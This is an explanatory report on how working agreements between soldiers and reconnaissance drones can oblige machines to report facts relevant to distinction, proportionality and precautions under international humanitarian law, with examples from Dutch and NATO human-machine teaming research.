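# Working Agreements Between Military Operators and Machines, and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law

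## What a working agreement is and what the law asks of the operator

Armed forces now send people and machines on missions together. For example, a drone plans its own route and software sorts the images from its cameras, while soldiers direct the drone and read the software's results. A working agreement is a set of rules, recorded before such a mission, that states which tasks the machine performs, which stay with its operator (the person who directs or supervises it), when control passes between them, and what the machine must report. The commander who decides whether to use force may be someone other than the operator.

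Some designers of these teams see the agreement as a way to help soldiers comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. IHL requires people to make judgements based on facts, but a soldier who sees the battlefield through a machine mostly has only the facts that the machine passes on. Their solution is a reporting duty, a clause that requires the machine to report a specified fact to a named person within a set time.

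The word "agreement" is slightly misleading, because a drone does not consent to anything. People write the rules, someone turns them into settings and procedures, and the machine then follows them or fails to. Whether the document has any legal force is a separate question, discussed later.

A working agreement is distinct from the rules of engagement, orders and user manuals that soldiers already work with. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. *Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen et al., 2022) describes them as typically covering means and measures but not goals. They come from higher command and apply equally to a platoon with no machine in it. A working agreement has to fit within them, since a team cannot give its drone a permission that the team itself lacks. An order is narrower and assigns a particular task, such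 as surveying a road before noon. The agreement stays in place across many orders and covers what they leave open, such as who examines the picture when a group of people appears on that road. A user manual describes what a machine can do, for every buyer. The agreement records what one team lets the machine do on one mission, which is usually less. For example, a team may not permit its drone to classify people by itself, even if the drone is able to.

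The idea of a working agreement came out of human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, and a good part of it came from Dutch naval work. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) started from a staffing problem. Fewer people were handling more information, so they risked being overwhelmed in busy periods and losing track of the situation in quiet ones. Adaptive automation addresses this by moving work between human and machine as the load changes. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski) describes a version in which the human and the machine each keep their own assessment of every ship and aircraft on the screen. At the lowest of four levels, the machine shows its assessment if the officer asks for it. At the second, it compares the two assessments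 and flags any difference. At the third, it acts by itself but alerts the officer, who can step in, and at the fourth it takes over the task entirely. Someone has to decide which objects and tasks sit at which level, and a working agreement is a way to write that down. An officer might hand over the contacts that are easy to identify and keep the ambiguous ones. *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* (Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx, 2018) applied the idea to disaster response, where a team of people and robots also has to respect values such as safety and privacy. By then the idea also existed as a design pattern, published in 2017, on which NATO has since worked.

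### The drone team

The example used throughout comes from Steen and colleagues, who built it with help from people who had served on military missions. In a fictional state, a separatist group uses terrorism against the population, and the United Nations Security Council mandates a group of countries to help the government restore order. Two soldiers and one drone are assigned to watch an area. The drone is unarmed and carries cameras, other sensors and a radio. It plans its own route within the areas the soldiers assign, circles a building to see it from several sides, and flies home if somebody jams its radio. One soldier operates the drone through a decision support system, which is software on a tablet-like device that gathers, analyses and shows information. The other soldier leads the team, makes its decisions and talks to headquarters.

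Steen and colleagues chose an unarmed drone partly to avoid the debate over autonomous weapons, which tends to overshadow other issues. The team detects, recognises and then identifies people and objects, and the operator may give a person a label such as "enemy troops, threat". The team may relay that label to headquarters for further investigation, and headquarters may choose to use lethal force. A wrong label can therefore lead to the labelled person's death, even though the team itself fires no weapon.

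### Three rules and what they presuppose

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, is the main treaty on how parties may conduct attacks. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, at all times. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. So whether a person may be attacked depends on conduct and timing as much as on identity. A villager who is firing a mortar may have a very different legal status from one who fired an hour ago, even though the two may look much the same in a still photograph.

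The proportionality rule, in Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol, forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Protocol gives no formula for comparing the two. Both are forecasts, so the decision-maker needs to know who is near the target and who is likely to be near it when the weapon lands. Steen and colleagues describe the rule more loosely, as weighing force against the goal it serves. The difference affects what a drone should report, because the treaty's wording makes expected civilian harm one of the two things to be compared.

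Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Even after the decision to attack, they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A drone still circling overhead may be their only means of finding this out.

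The operator has fewer direct legal duties than one might expect. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so a reconnaissance flight is not an attack. The detailed duties in Article 57 fall on the people who plan or decide upon attacks, who in the example are probably at headquarters. The operator does have the more general duty in the same article to take constant care to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. But the operator matters legally mainly as a source of information. Headquarters must do everything feasible to verify a target, and when the drone team is the only unit with a view of it, verification consists largely of what the operator saw and passed on.

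### What the decision-maker knew, or could have found out

Each of the three rules depends on knowledge, and nobody has perfect knowledge in war. States addressed this in declarations attached to the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Austria declared in 1982 that the information "actually available at the time of the decision" is decisive. Belgium's 1986 declaration added the qualification that the information must also have been feasible for the commander to obtain. Canada's 1990 declaration refers to information reasonably available at the time and rules out judging commanders by what came to light afterwards. Australia's 1991 declaration refers to the commander's assessment of information from all sources.

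These statements protect commanders from being judged in hindsight, but not if they chose not to look, because the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target still applies. Canada defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking account of all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military. Algeria's 1989 declaration also mentions the means available. This matters because a force with a drone over the village can find out more than a force without one, so more is feasible for it and the law can require more of it.

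Suppose the drone films a family entering a warehouse at dawn. No one watches the recording, and headquarters orders a strike on the warehouse at nine. On Austria's wording, one could argue either way about whether the information was available. On Belgium's, the question is whether the commander could feasibly have obtained it, and it is hard to maintain that he could not if a simple setting would have sent the sighting to the operator's tablet. The declarations date from 1982 to 1991 and leave open what "available" means when a fact is stored in a machine and no one has seen it. A reporting duty removes much of the doubt, at least for the facts it lists. It can also weaken the commander's position, because he can no longer claim that he did not know.

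### Which states the rules bind

According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The Protocol covers international armed conflicts, so it does not apply to the drone team's conflict, which is between a government and an insurgent group inside one state. The main treaty rule in Steen and colleagues' scenario is Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which protects people who take no part in the fighting, including soldiers who have laid down their weapons or fallen ill.

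Customary law fills most of the gap. It consists of rules that arise from a general practice which states accept as law, and these rules bind a state even without its formal acceptance, as Els Debuf explained when she headed customary law work at the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (remarks on the Charity & Security Network website). According to the ICRC, the rules on the conduct of hostilities are found mainly in Protocol I and in parallel customary rules for both international and non-international conflicts. One reason the ICRC (1995) took on the task of identifying customary rules was that a treaty does not bind a state that never joined it. The drone team is therefore bound by the customary rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The Protocol's articles remain the most convenient statement of these rules, though a lawyer advising this mission would check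 each detail against the customary rule.

### Meaningful human control

Designers usually aim for "meaningful human control", a standard that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and does not appear in the Protocol. People use the term in several ways. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful definition for this report: people make all the moral decisions and have the conditions they need to make them, such as enough time, information and awareness of the situation. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values. It could be whether to fire a weapon, or whether to keep a surveillance drone low over civilians when doing so reduces their privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision if people made it beforehand.

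Steen and colleagues argue that operators lack meaningful control if they have to micromanage the drone, which is too much control, or if they follow its output without thinking, which is too little. They tie the standard to two conditions for holding a person responsible. The information condition requires that operators can learn what is happening and foresee what may follow. The control condition requires freedom of action, meaning that soldiers can interpret the system's output and use their own judgement. Neither condition is much use without the other. A soldier may know that there are children in the building but have no means of stopping the process that leads to a strike, or may be able to stop it but have no idea who is inside. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare the second case to a driver whose autonomous car suddenly hands back full control in a difficult traffic situation. The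 driver is blamed for a design fault despite never really having been in control.

A working agreement bears on both conditions through its reporting duties and its rules on who decides. People disagree about how much information is enough. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), sets a high standard. It says that whoever launches an attack should at that moment be fully aware of the situation in the target area and its context. One drone over a village cannot provide that awareness. "Sufficient" awareness is a more attainable standard, but designers who adopt it then have to explain what is sufficient for each decision.

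Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, looked for a general answer on what type and degree of human-machine interaction IHL requires, and found two competing readings instead. If IHL regulates only effects, armed forces may combine people and machines however they like, provided the results are lawful. If it also requires human beings to make certain evaluations, some arrangements are unlawful even when they turn out well. The paper covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which the drone team does not have. The disagreement still matters to the team, because software that labels a man a threat has arguably begun the evaluation that the principle of distinction requires. On the first reading, a working agreement is worth having only if it prevents unlawful harm. On the second, it is also useful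 for keeping that evaluation in human hands.

### The central claim

The argument for working agreements is that they oblige the machine to report, so the operator knows the morally relevant facts (those that could change which decision is lawful or morally right) and can make a decision that respects the law. They don't guarantee such a decision, because an operator who knows every relevant fact may still decide badly.

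Some advocates of human-machine partnership omit that qualification and say that working agreements ensure operators receive the facts they need for decisions that comply with IHL. Van Diggelen and colleagues are more cautious about their team design patterns, which are reusable templates for dividing tasks between people and machines. They write that the patterns support meaningful human control but "do not guarantee" it by themselves. The team or the organisation above it has to supply the conditions for that control, for example by making sure that nobody is surprised by a handover. A working agreement also divides tasks on paper in advance, so the same caution ought to apply to it.

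The drone team helps show why. For a child in a courtyard to affect a decision at headquarters, the camera has to capture the child, the software has to recognise the child, and the tablet has to show the detection. The operator then has to notice it and tell the team leader, who has to report it up the chain of command before anyone orders a strike. A reporting duty covers the step from the software to the tablet. It does not help a child under a roof, whom the camera cannot see, and it does not cover the radio call to headquarters.

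## Deciding which facts the operator must receive

A reporting duty has to name the facts it covers, but the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not list them, so designers have to work them out. They can start from a decision that a rule governs, ask which facts would change the lawful answer if they were different, and then check whether the drone could detect the difference. Suppose the drone films a man at a roadside, and headquarters may later consider a strike on him. The rule of distinction allows the strike only if he is a fighter, or a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities at that moment. The rifle on his back and the hole he is digging are therefore relevant, but the colour of his truck is not, unless headquarters is looking for a truck of that colour.

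### From the rules to a list

Steen and colleagues give the operator six labels for the people in the picture. Enemy troops are a "threat" or "no-threat", while non-combatants and the team's own troops are "important" or "unimportant". These labels fit the law badly. An enemy soldier asleep in a barracks and a wounded one who can no longer defend himself could both be labelled "no-threat", but the first is generally still a lawful target and the second is not. A civilian who has temporarily taken up a weapon has no obvious label. A commander who receives only the label cannot tell what conduct it was based on, so the drone should also report what the person is doing or carrying and when the camera recorded it.

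The commander also needs to know how the software arrived at a label. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states accept markers such as height, age, gait and assigned gender to help tell fighters from civilians, or presume that anyone inside a defined area of heavy fighting is a legitimate target. Other states and some civil society organisations object to both practices. IHL does not expressly forbid such markers, but relying on them alone arguably does not meet the law's requirements. A team leader who reads "fighter" on the tablet should be able to see whether the software inferred it from a rifle or from the person's gait.

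The list should also include any doubt about whether a person is a civilian. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so software that displays only its best guess leaves out information that could change the operator's decision. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts consider this presumption hard to program because it requires a judgement about context. That is a good reason to have a person apply the presumption, but the drone can still report the doubt to that person.

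A fighter who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) is not a lawful target. The ICRC definition covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. DCAF, a Geneva centre for the governance of armed forces and police, notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to kill or wound a combatant who has surrendered. The drone therefore has to report visible signs of surrender or injury, such as raised hands, a dropped weapon, a white cloth, or a body that does not move after an explosion. It also has to report signs of a hostile act or an attempt to escape, such as a man who drops his rifle and then runs. If no soldiers are nearby, a fighter who raises his hands to a drone shows his intention to surrender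 only to whoever is watching the video.

Buildings are difficult because their use changes. States and experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted would rely more on technical indicators for objects that are military by nature, such as a base, than for a bridge or a school temporarily used as a headquarters. Camera images may be enough to identify a base by its layout, but they cannot show from the roof that a house is a clinic. The list therefore has to draw on a database of protected sites as well as the drone's sensors, and it has to include signs of military use, such as armed men carrying crates inside. Even when there are such signs, a hospital that the enemy misuses keeps its protection under the Additional Protocols until the attacker has given a warning and the enemy has ignored it. Whether anyone has given that warning is therefore also a relevant fact, and headquarters is more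 likely to know it than the drone team.

A proportionality judgement rests on two forecasts, one of civilian harm and one of military advantage, and the drone can help only with the first. It can count the people in a street, record how many entered a house and how many left, and note that a market opens next door at ten. The military advantage of a strike depends on plans that the drone team may never have seen. Boulanin and colleagues report that opponents of automated judgement also argue that military advantage has no hard metric and depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. The drone should therefore report the counts and times that go into the forecast of civilian harm, instead of a verdict such as "low collateral risk", which would hide them.

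Designers can easily overlook alternatives because they haven't happened, but the law requires attackers to consider them. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists among the attacker's duties choosing the objective that endangers civilians least, whenever there is a choice, and giving warning. The drone team's machine should therefore report that the truck under watch has left the village for an empty road, that the street empties at dusk, or that the house has a back door through which a family could leave after a warning.

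Each of these items needs a stated degree of certainty. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) criticises the tendency to treat the required certainty about a target as a single threshold, arguing that this does not reflect how armed forces select targets. If the certainty that a commander needs varies from case to case, setting a drone to report only detections above 80 per cent takes away the commander's decision about how much certainty is enough. A 30 per cent chance that the figure in the yard is a child is well worth reporting, although the same chance that he is a fighter would do very little to justify an attack.

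Each item also needs a time, especially a report that something is absent. "No civilians in the building" could mean that the drone has watched every door since dawn or that it looked once at nine. In the earlier example, a family entered a warehouse at dawn and headquarters ordered a strike at nine. If the drone left at seven to change its battery and came back at eight, the accurate report is that a family went in, nobody has seen them come out, and nobody was watching between seven and eight.

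### Finding what the rules leave out

Working from the rules at a desk produces a first draft. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a procedure that could correct it, although they propose it for designing human control in general. Designers first analyze the task and its context with people who know the work. They establish who makes moral decisions and when, what those people need to know, what information they have, and how much time pressure they are under. They also examine the machine, including which sensor data it has and how it interprets them. Even a quick analysis of the drone team shows that a fact can be on the tablet's screen and still not reach the person who needs it, because the operator watches the tablet but the team leader makes the decisions.

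The analysis yields scenarios in which everything goes to plan and "what if" scenarios in which things go wrong. In one "what if" scenario, somebody jams the radio while the drone is watching a house. The drone flies home, as its designers intended, but headquarters may go on treating the last picture as current, so the time at which observation stopped is added to the list of facts the operator must receive. In another, the man labelled a "threat" walks into a school. In a third, the drone finds a wounded fighter whom nobody is planning to attack. A designer who thought only about strikes would have left his location off the list, but it must be reported because Common Article 3 requires the parties to collect and care for the wounded.

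In moral risk analysis, participants list values, then go through each of these scenarios and mark the points where serving one value means sacrificing another. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a robot that could inspect a house for terrorist activity, which would serve the community's safety but intrude on the residents' privacy. They hold that people must make such decisions, so whoever decides at each marked point will need facts. Some of these facts have little to do with the law on attacks. Steen and colleagues note that a drone flying low over a village can disturb the villagers and seem threatening even when it is unarmed. Such a flight is not an attack, but the operator should still be told how the villagers react.

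Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend diverse participants, such as military personnel, ethicists and representatives of civilians. A civilian representative who knows the area might point out that herders there carry rifles to guard their animals, or that wedding guests fire into the air. Without that person, the participants could list "armed men gathering" as a warning sign and leave out the facts that would explain it. An ethicist might notice that the team's own safety is outweighing every other value without anyone having decided that it should. The participants also have to be immersed enough in a scenario to appreciate the conflict. Designers can achieve this by guiding them through the scenario, having them help write it, or using virtual reality. Van Diggelen and colleagues tried parts of the method in a workshop described later, but its participants were soldiers, so it doesn't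 show what civilians would have added.

### Four displays for the same drone

People who agree on what is happening in a scenario may still disagree about which facts the operator's screen should show. Steen and colleagues explored this in a thought experiment. They kept the team and its task the same but designed the drone and its decision support system four times, each time from a different ethical perspective. They intended the displays as sketches, not as designs to be built as drawn, and did not test them on operators.

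The utilitarian drone lists its possible actions and judges each by its outcomes, calculating the benefits and drawbacks. Its display shows an object it could not classify, with a small green bar for the expected benefits to local civilians and a large red bar for the risk to the team's own troops. The operator can change the scope of the estimate. The small setting covers less than a kilometre and less than an hour, the medium one several kilometres and several hours, and the large one up to 100 kilometres and 48 hours, with more uncertainty. The choice of setting can therefore determine whether the estimate includes a harm that will occur tomorrow.

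Deontology starts from people's duties to others and the rights of those others. The deontological drone follows fixed rules, such as staying inside its assigned area. A pop-up on the display lists duties and rights that are probably relevant and suggests consulting a commander, which also creates a record in case the decision must be reconstructed later. Steen and colleagues give the example of a duty to protect civilians' rights under Article 4 of the Fourth Geneva Convention. The example is awkward because Article 4 defines who counts as a protected person, and nearly all of the Convention applies only to international conflicts, which the one in the scenario is not. Steen and colleagues let the soldiers judge whether a suggested duty applies, but a soldier in a hurry is unlikely to catch such a mistake.

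Relational ethics, which draws on feminist ethics and the ethics of care, treats people as dependent on one another. A relational drone would fly around a religious building or cultural event instead of over it. If the drone films a hospital, the display adds its manager's name and photograph, along with database information about its role as an employer and distributor of food and water. The operator can then see that damage to the hospital would deprive the area of more than medical care. The information may be wrong, as Steen and colleagues acknowledge, and fighters may pose as civilians.

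Virtue ethics concerns character and how people develop it. The drone would record its contributions to past missions and learn from them and from other drones. Its display would remind the operator of virtues that the situation may call for and give an example to follow, such as "Lieutenant Jones in Peace Mission, 2018", whom the operator would ideally know from training. Because this adds no facts about the people on the ground, virtue ethics is a poor source for a list of reportable facts, though it could be useful in briefings and debriefings, when soldiers have time to reflect.

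If armed men stood at the gate of that hospital, an operator who saw a long red bar for the risk to his own side might well label the building a threat. If the screen instead showed the manager's face and the town's water supply, he might ask for another pass first. Both displays could be accurate, but whoever chose between them influenced his decision, so choosing the facts is a moral choice. The law limits that choice, because no ethical perspective justifies leaving out a fact on which distinction, proportionality or precautions depends. Beyond that minimum, Steen and colleagues propose combining the four perspectives. They leave open whether soldiers could use them all during an operation, and whether the soldier, the commander or someone higher up should decide which comes first.

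### What a total conceals

The utilitarian design comes with a worked sum, for a drone that has to choose between flying high and flying low. Steen and colleagues use the formula

u = 5t + 3p + r

where *t* is the safety of the team's own troops, *p* is the "hearts and minds" of the local population and *r* is the drone's ability to return to base. The weights give the troops' safety the most importance and the drone's return the least. The first two rows below are from Steen and colleagues, and the last two apply their formula to new numbers.

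| Flight | t | p | r | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Low | 2 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Low, where this makes the troops safer | 4 | −2 | 1 | 15 |
| A different flight that upsets nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Flying high beats flying low by 12 to 5. Six points of the difference come from the population's reaction and one from the drone's return, but an operator who sees only the totals cannot know that. The low flight's score is positive, which does not suggest harm to anyone, and a flight that upsets nobody can also score 5. In the third row, the low flight wins by 15 to 12, although the villagers are just as upset as before. The gain in the troops' safety outweighs the harm to the villagers, and the total does not show that harm.

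Steen and colleagues call the example a gross simplification and say that the weights would have to match the rules of engagement and the values of both the soldiers' country and the local one. Even with better weights, the operator would not see the −2. The formula also measures the population's feelings and has no term for civilians killed or injured. That may not matter much when choosing an altitude, but anyone who reused the formula to compare targets would leave out the harm that the proportionality rule is about.

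The drone study describes letting the drone choose its own altitude as reasonable. A year later, van Diggelen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, treated flying low over civilians as a moral decision that a person has to make. The second view is more convincing once there are people below, because the weights determine how much their distress counts. On either view, a working agreement can require the drone to report each term separately and to flag any negative value for civilians, however high the total.

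### Fighters on the roof

Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. It is a good test of whether a careful enough procedure could produce a complete list of the facts the operator must receive. American troops come under fire from Taliban fighters on top of a small apartment block. The building may contain families, civilians held by the Taliban, or people sheltering from the war. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach or enter it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw.

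Suppose the soldiers had the drone and every item discussed so far. The drone reports armed men firing now, no sign of surrender, a residential building, and a neighbouring roof from which soldiers might get a clear shot. The list also includes the number of civilians inside, the fact that matters most, but the drone can only report it as "unknown".

Someone could try to find out who is inside, but people disagree about who should bear the risk. The philosopher Jeff McMahan quotes Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, who argue that soldiers in this position owe it to the civilians to accept some danger and move closer, either to learn who is there or to get a direct shot at the fighters, rather than pull back and call in a strike. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin disagree. As Walzer (2016) describes their position, morality cannot require any additional risk, at least from Israeli soldiers fighting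 under the conditions they describe in Gaza. The two sides could therefore accept all the information on the same tablet and still give opposite orders.

A drone makes this disagreement less pressing, since it can fly past the windows without endangering a soldier. But if the drone finds only drawn curtains, a report of "0 civilians detected" would make an air strike look safe, while the equally accurate "Interior not visible, occupants unknown" would not.

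Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that distinction and proportionality offer little guidance in this dilemma. That seems right for the choice between approaching and withdrawing. The conclusion is less convincing for the air strike, because a force that had a drone overhead and did not use it to look would struggle to show that it had taken all feasible precautions. The choice can also depend on facts a camera cannot show. The colonel thought withdrawal was sometimes right because his side could fight slowly and would have other chances at the same fighters, but an army that expects a ceasefire within days may not have those chances.

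### Facts that nobody listed

The list in the rooftop case had an entry for the missing fact, but a more basic objection is that nobody can say in advance which facts will be relevant. Van Diggelen and colleagues themselves observe that small changes in context can have large implications for a moral assessment. A white sheet that would be laundry on a washing line may signal surrender when it is on a stick. A man with a shovel in a field at noon is probably a farmer, but on a patrol route at night he may be burying a bomb. A list could even do harm if operators come to assume that anything not on it doesn't matter.

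Military staffs have long had to decide which facts a commander must receive. The J7 directorate of the US Joint Staff defines a commander's critical information requirement as an information requirement that the commander has identified as critical to timely decisions. Staffs write these requirements before an operation and revise them as it unfolds. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a collection manager who routinely reassessed the requirements about the enemy throughout an operation, and advises staffs to do the same with those about their own forces.

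Revising the list still leaves out whatever nobody has thought of yet, which US doctrine calls "exceptional information". Honorato and McConnell's *Timely & Effective Decisions in Complex Environments* explains this as information that would have answered one of the commander's requirements if anyone had foreseen the need for it. The paper notes that the requirements written during planning often never come up, while unforeseen threats and opportunities do. A working agreement can cover such information by giving the machine a general duty to report anything unexpected or anything it cannot classify. This answers the objection well, because the list no longer has to be complete.

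Turning this duty into software settings is harder than writing it down. "Unclassified" is easier to implement than "unexpected", because the drone can simply send a picture whenever the software's confidence in its best label falls below a set level. "Unexpected" requires a record of what is normal, so that the drone can report an empty market at market time. A conflict between sources can also trigger a report, for example when the database lists a school and the camera shows men unloading mortar rounds there. All these reports take up the operator's attention. If the software examines 2,000 objects an hour and fails to classify 2 per cent of them, the operator receives 40 reports of unclassified objects an hour, or one every 90 seconds.

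These triggers will miss some facts. If the software classifies a shepherd's staff as a rifle with 95 per cent confidence, it will not report an unclassified object. At the wedding, it may identify every car, man and rifle correctly without the operator learning that it is a wedding. Honorato and McConnell give an example of the experience it can take to recognise why something familiar matters. At a US Army training centre, exercising units always placed their radar for locating enemy guns on the same high ground, and the opposing force knew it. A warrant officer with ten years' experience on radar crews chose a site where the radar worked less well but was hidden from the enemy. The radar survived and helped his side destroy all of the opposing unit's howitzers. Image software could have identified that high ground correctly without flagging anything unusual about it.

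For this reason, the general duty should apply to the soldiers as well as the drone. The operator needs access to the raw video and the freedom to send the drone back for another look. She should also have to tell the team leader about anything that seems odd, even if she cannot yet say why it matters. The team leader then has to treat the report as a possible reason to change the plan. In 1862, Union soldiers found a copy of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's orders detailing his army's movements. The orders reached the Union commander, George McClellan, but according to Honorato and McConnell, he took six hours to adjust his own army's movements and lost much of the advantage.

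## Writing the agreement

Designers with a list of relevant facts still have to decide who must report each one, to whom and how quickly, and then find a way to make a drone follow those rules. Most researchers who developed working agreements were interested in dividing up tasks, so their examples tend to be about who searches a building or steers a robot. Their methods also work for reporting duties, because informing somebody is a task too.

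### From a design pattern to working software

Gutzwiller, Espinosa, Kenny and Lange wrote the 2017 design pattern for working agreements. A design pattern pairs a recurring problem with a reusable solution. Christopher Alexander invented such patterns for architecture, and software engineers adopted them in the 1990s. This one addresses the problem that a person and a machine have to cooperate although they make decisions in very different ways. According to Leijnse's summary in *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (2021), people record their preferences about who does each task and how, and both the person and the machine consult that record. The person can then predict what the machine will do without understanding its algorithms.

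An older precedent is the letter of agreement that neighbouring air traffic control units sign to settle how they hand aircraft over to each other. Los Angeles and Tijuana had one in 1990. The controllers at both ends could read that letter, but a working agreement also has to exist in a form that a drone can follow.

Designers can test an agreement by measuring the quantity and quality of the team's work. For the drone team, quantity alone would be a poor measure. An agreement that stopped the drone from interrupting its operator might let the team survey twice as many houses but miss the families inside them. A better measure would be the share of reportable facts that reached the right person in time. The pattern's developers expected agreements to increase people's trust in the machine, but Leijnse presents this as a belief, not a finding. The developers also doubted that any one approach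 would suit every team. HFM-247, the NATO group that took up the pattern, studied how people and autonomous systems can work together.

Design patterns are advice to designers, and a robot cannot execute them. Mioch and colleagues therefore asked what minimal set of concepts a computer needs to represent a working agreement, and tested their answer in TRADR, a European project on robots for disaster response. A TRADR team had a leader, two operators with ground robots and a third with a drone, and it explored the site of an industrial accident over several sorties. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting framework. Each agreement has at least one debtor, who owes an action to at least one creditor, and the same party cannot be both. The antecedent is the condition that triggers the duty, and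 the consequent is the task the debtor must then carry out. The consequent can have a lifespan, after which the duty lapses.

Under the framework, the parties accept an agreement in advance, but it becomes active only when its antecedent comes true. An agreement to report gas, for example, could stay dormant for days until a sensor detects some. After a failure, investigators can use this distinction to check whether the parties never accepted the duty or the software never registered the gas. The framework counts a robot among the accepting parties because it can be a debtor, though it is doubtful whether a machine can be party to an agreement in any deeper sense.

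The project tested the framework with firefighters in Rotterdam in June and November 2017. The agreements covered communication and the allocation of tasks, and the robot timed its notifications according to people's mental load. The robot could not measure mental load, so a human observer judged it and entered it into the database during the mission. Mioch and colleagues found that the system made the robot adapt as they wanted, and they used the tests to refine the framework. The firefighters agreed that a team needs explicit agreements about communication and tasks, including with its robots, but the team leaders differed over the terms.

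This is fairly weak evidence for military use. The software ran and the firefighters liked the idea, but the published results do not show that the agreements improved anyone's decisions. The work in Rotterdam also did not require anyone to distinguish fighters from civilians.

In the November trial, the TRADR software was also supposed to detect when a task started or finished, using speech, location and sensor data. According to Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, it detected none of them, so the team had to update the task list by hand. They entered only 23 per cent of the tasks and updates in one sortie and 56 per cent in another, because switching their attention to the list was too demanding. A duty that applies "while the team is searching a house" is useless if the software does not detect that the search has begun. Where possible, a trigger should depend on something the machine detects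 reliably, such as its position or battery level.

Leijnse built on this work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In the scenario, a firefighter is dealing with a leak of hazardous substances when a change in the weather endangers him. The team has already agreed whom the software should involve, what type of notification to use, and whether a robot should take over the task. Thirteen firefighters and eleven TNO experts contributed to the research, which also included a computer simulation. Leijnse concluded that tailoring notifications and behaviour in this way would probably improve team performance significantly. That conclusion rests largely on participants' ratings of the design, and nobody measured a real team's performance.

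*Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, from an earlier project by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes enforcing such rules with a framework called KAoS. Its policies permit, forbid or require an action in a given situation, or waive a requirement to act. For example, a policy might require a robot to beep before it moves. A separate piece of software called a guard checks each movement against the policies and ensures that the robot beeps first. Because the rule is kept outside the robot's own program, people can read and edit it without changing the source code.

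They also wrote policies for duties that fall on a whole team, such as keeping an astronaut safe on Mars. No single agent can execute "ensure safety", so a leader or volunteer must make a plan and assign the steps. For the same reason, a drone could not act on a clause that obliges "the team" to protect civilians.

Later work has changed how teams develop their rules and how they give them to machines. *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns* describes an interface for recording and refining patterns of cooperation that emerge as people and software work together, so the team does not have to foresee every pattern. *Designing by Degree*, another naval study, presents three patterns for delegating control of an uncrewed vessel.

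The most recent work concerns agents built on large language models, which can converse in ordinary language and use other programs to carry out tasks. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 guidelines, drawn from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, then refined with ten more experts. The guidelines were written for workplaces, but some would suit a drone team, such as the guideline that teammates should inform each other of their capabilities and limitations. Designers can train the model to follow the guidelines or put them in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before work starts. The machine can then receive a rule as an English sentence, which was not possible with TRADR or KAoS.

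### The parts of a clause

The concepts from TRADR cover much of what a reporting duty needs, and KAoS adds deadlines. Drafters also have to decide what happens if nobody responds and who may change the terms.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | Who owes the report | The drone |
| Creditor | Who must receive it | The operator |
| Trigger | When the duty applies | The software puts the chance that a person in view is a civilian at 20 per cent or more |
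| Content | What the report includes | An image and the software's confidence |
| Deadline | How soon the report is due | 5 seconds after the trigger |
| Fallback | What happens if nobody responds | The drone withdraws after 30 seconds |
| Authority to change | Who may alter the terms | The team leader, before the mission |

The party owed a duty under one clause often has to owe a duty under the next. For example, if one clause requires the drone to report to the operator, the next should require the operator to pass the report on, so that it also reaches the team leader and headquarters.

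The content of a message needs as much care as its trigger. Leijnse recounts workshops in which Italian firefighters helped to identify dilemmas about rescue robots, including how far to process the robots' information to make it easier to digest, at the risk of losing or misrepresenting some of it. Sending the image with the confidence figure reduces that risk. Drafters also have to choose whether the machine gives information or advice. "Possible civilian, 35 per cent" leaves more of the judgement to the operator than "do not label as threat".

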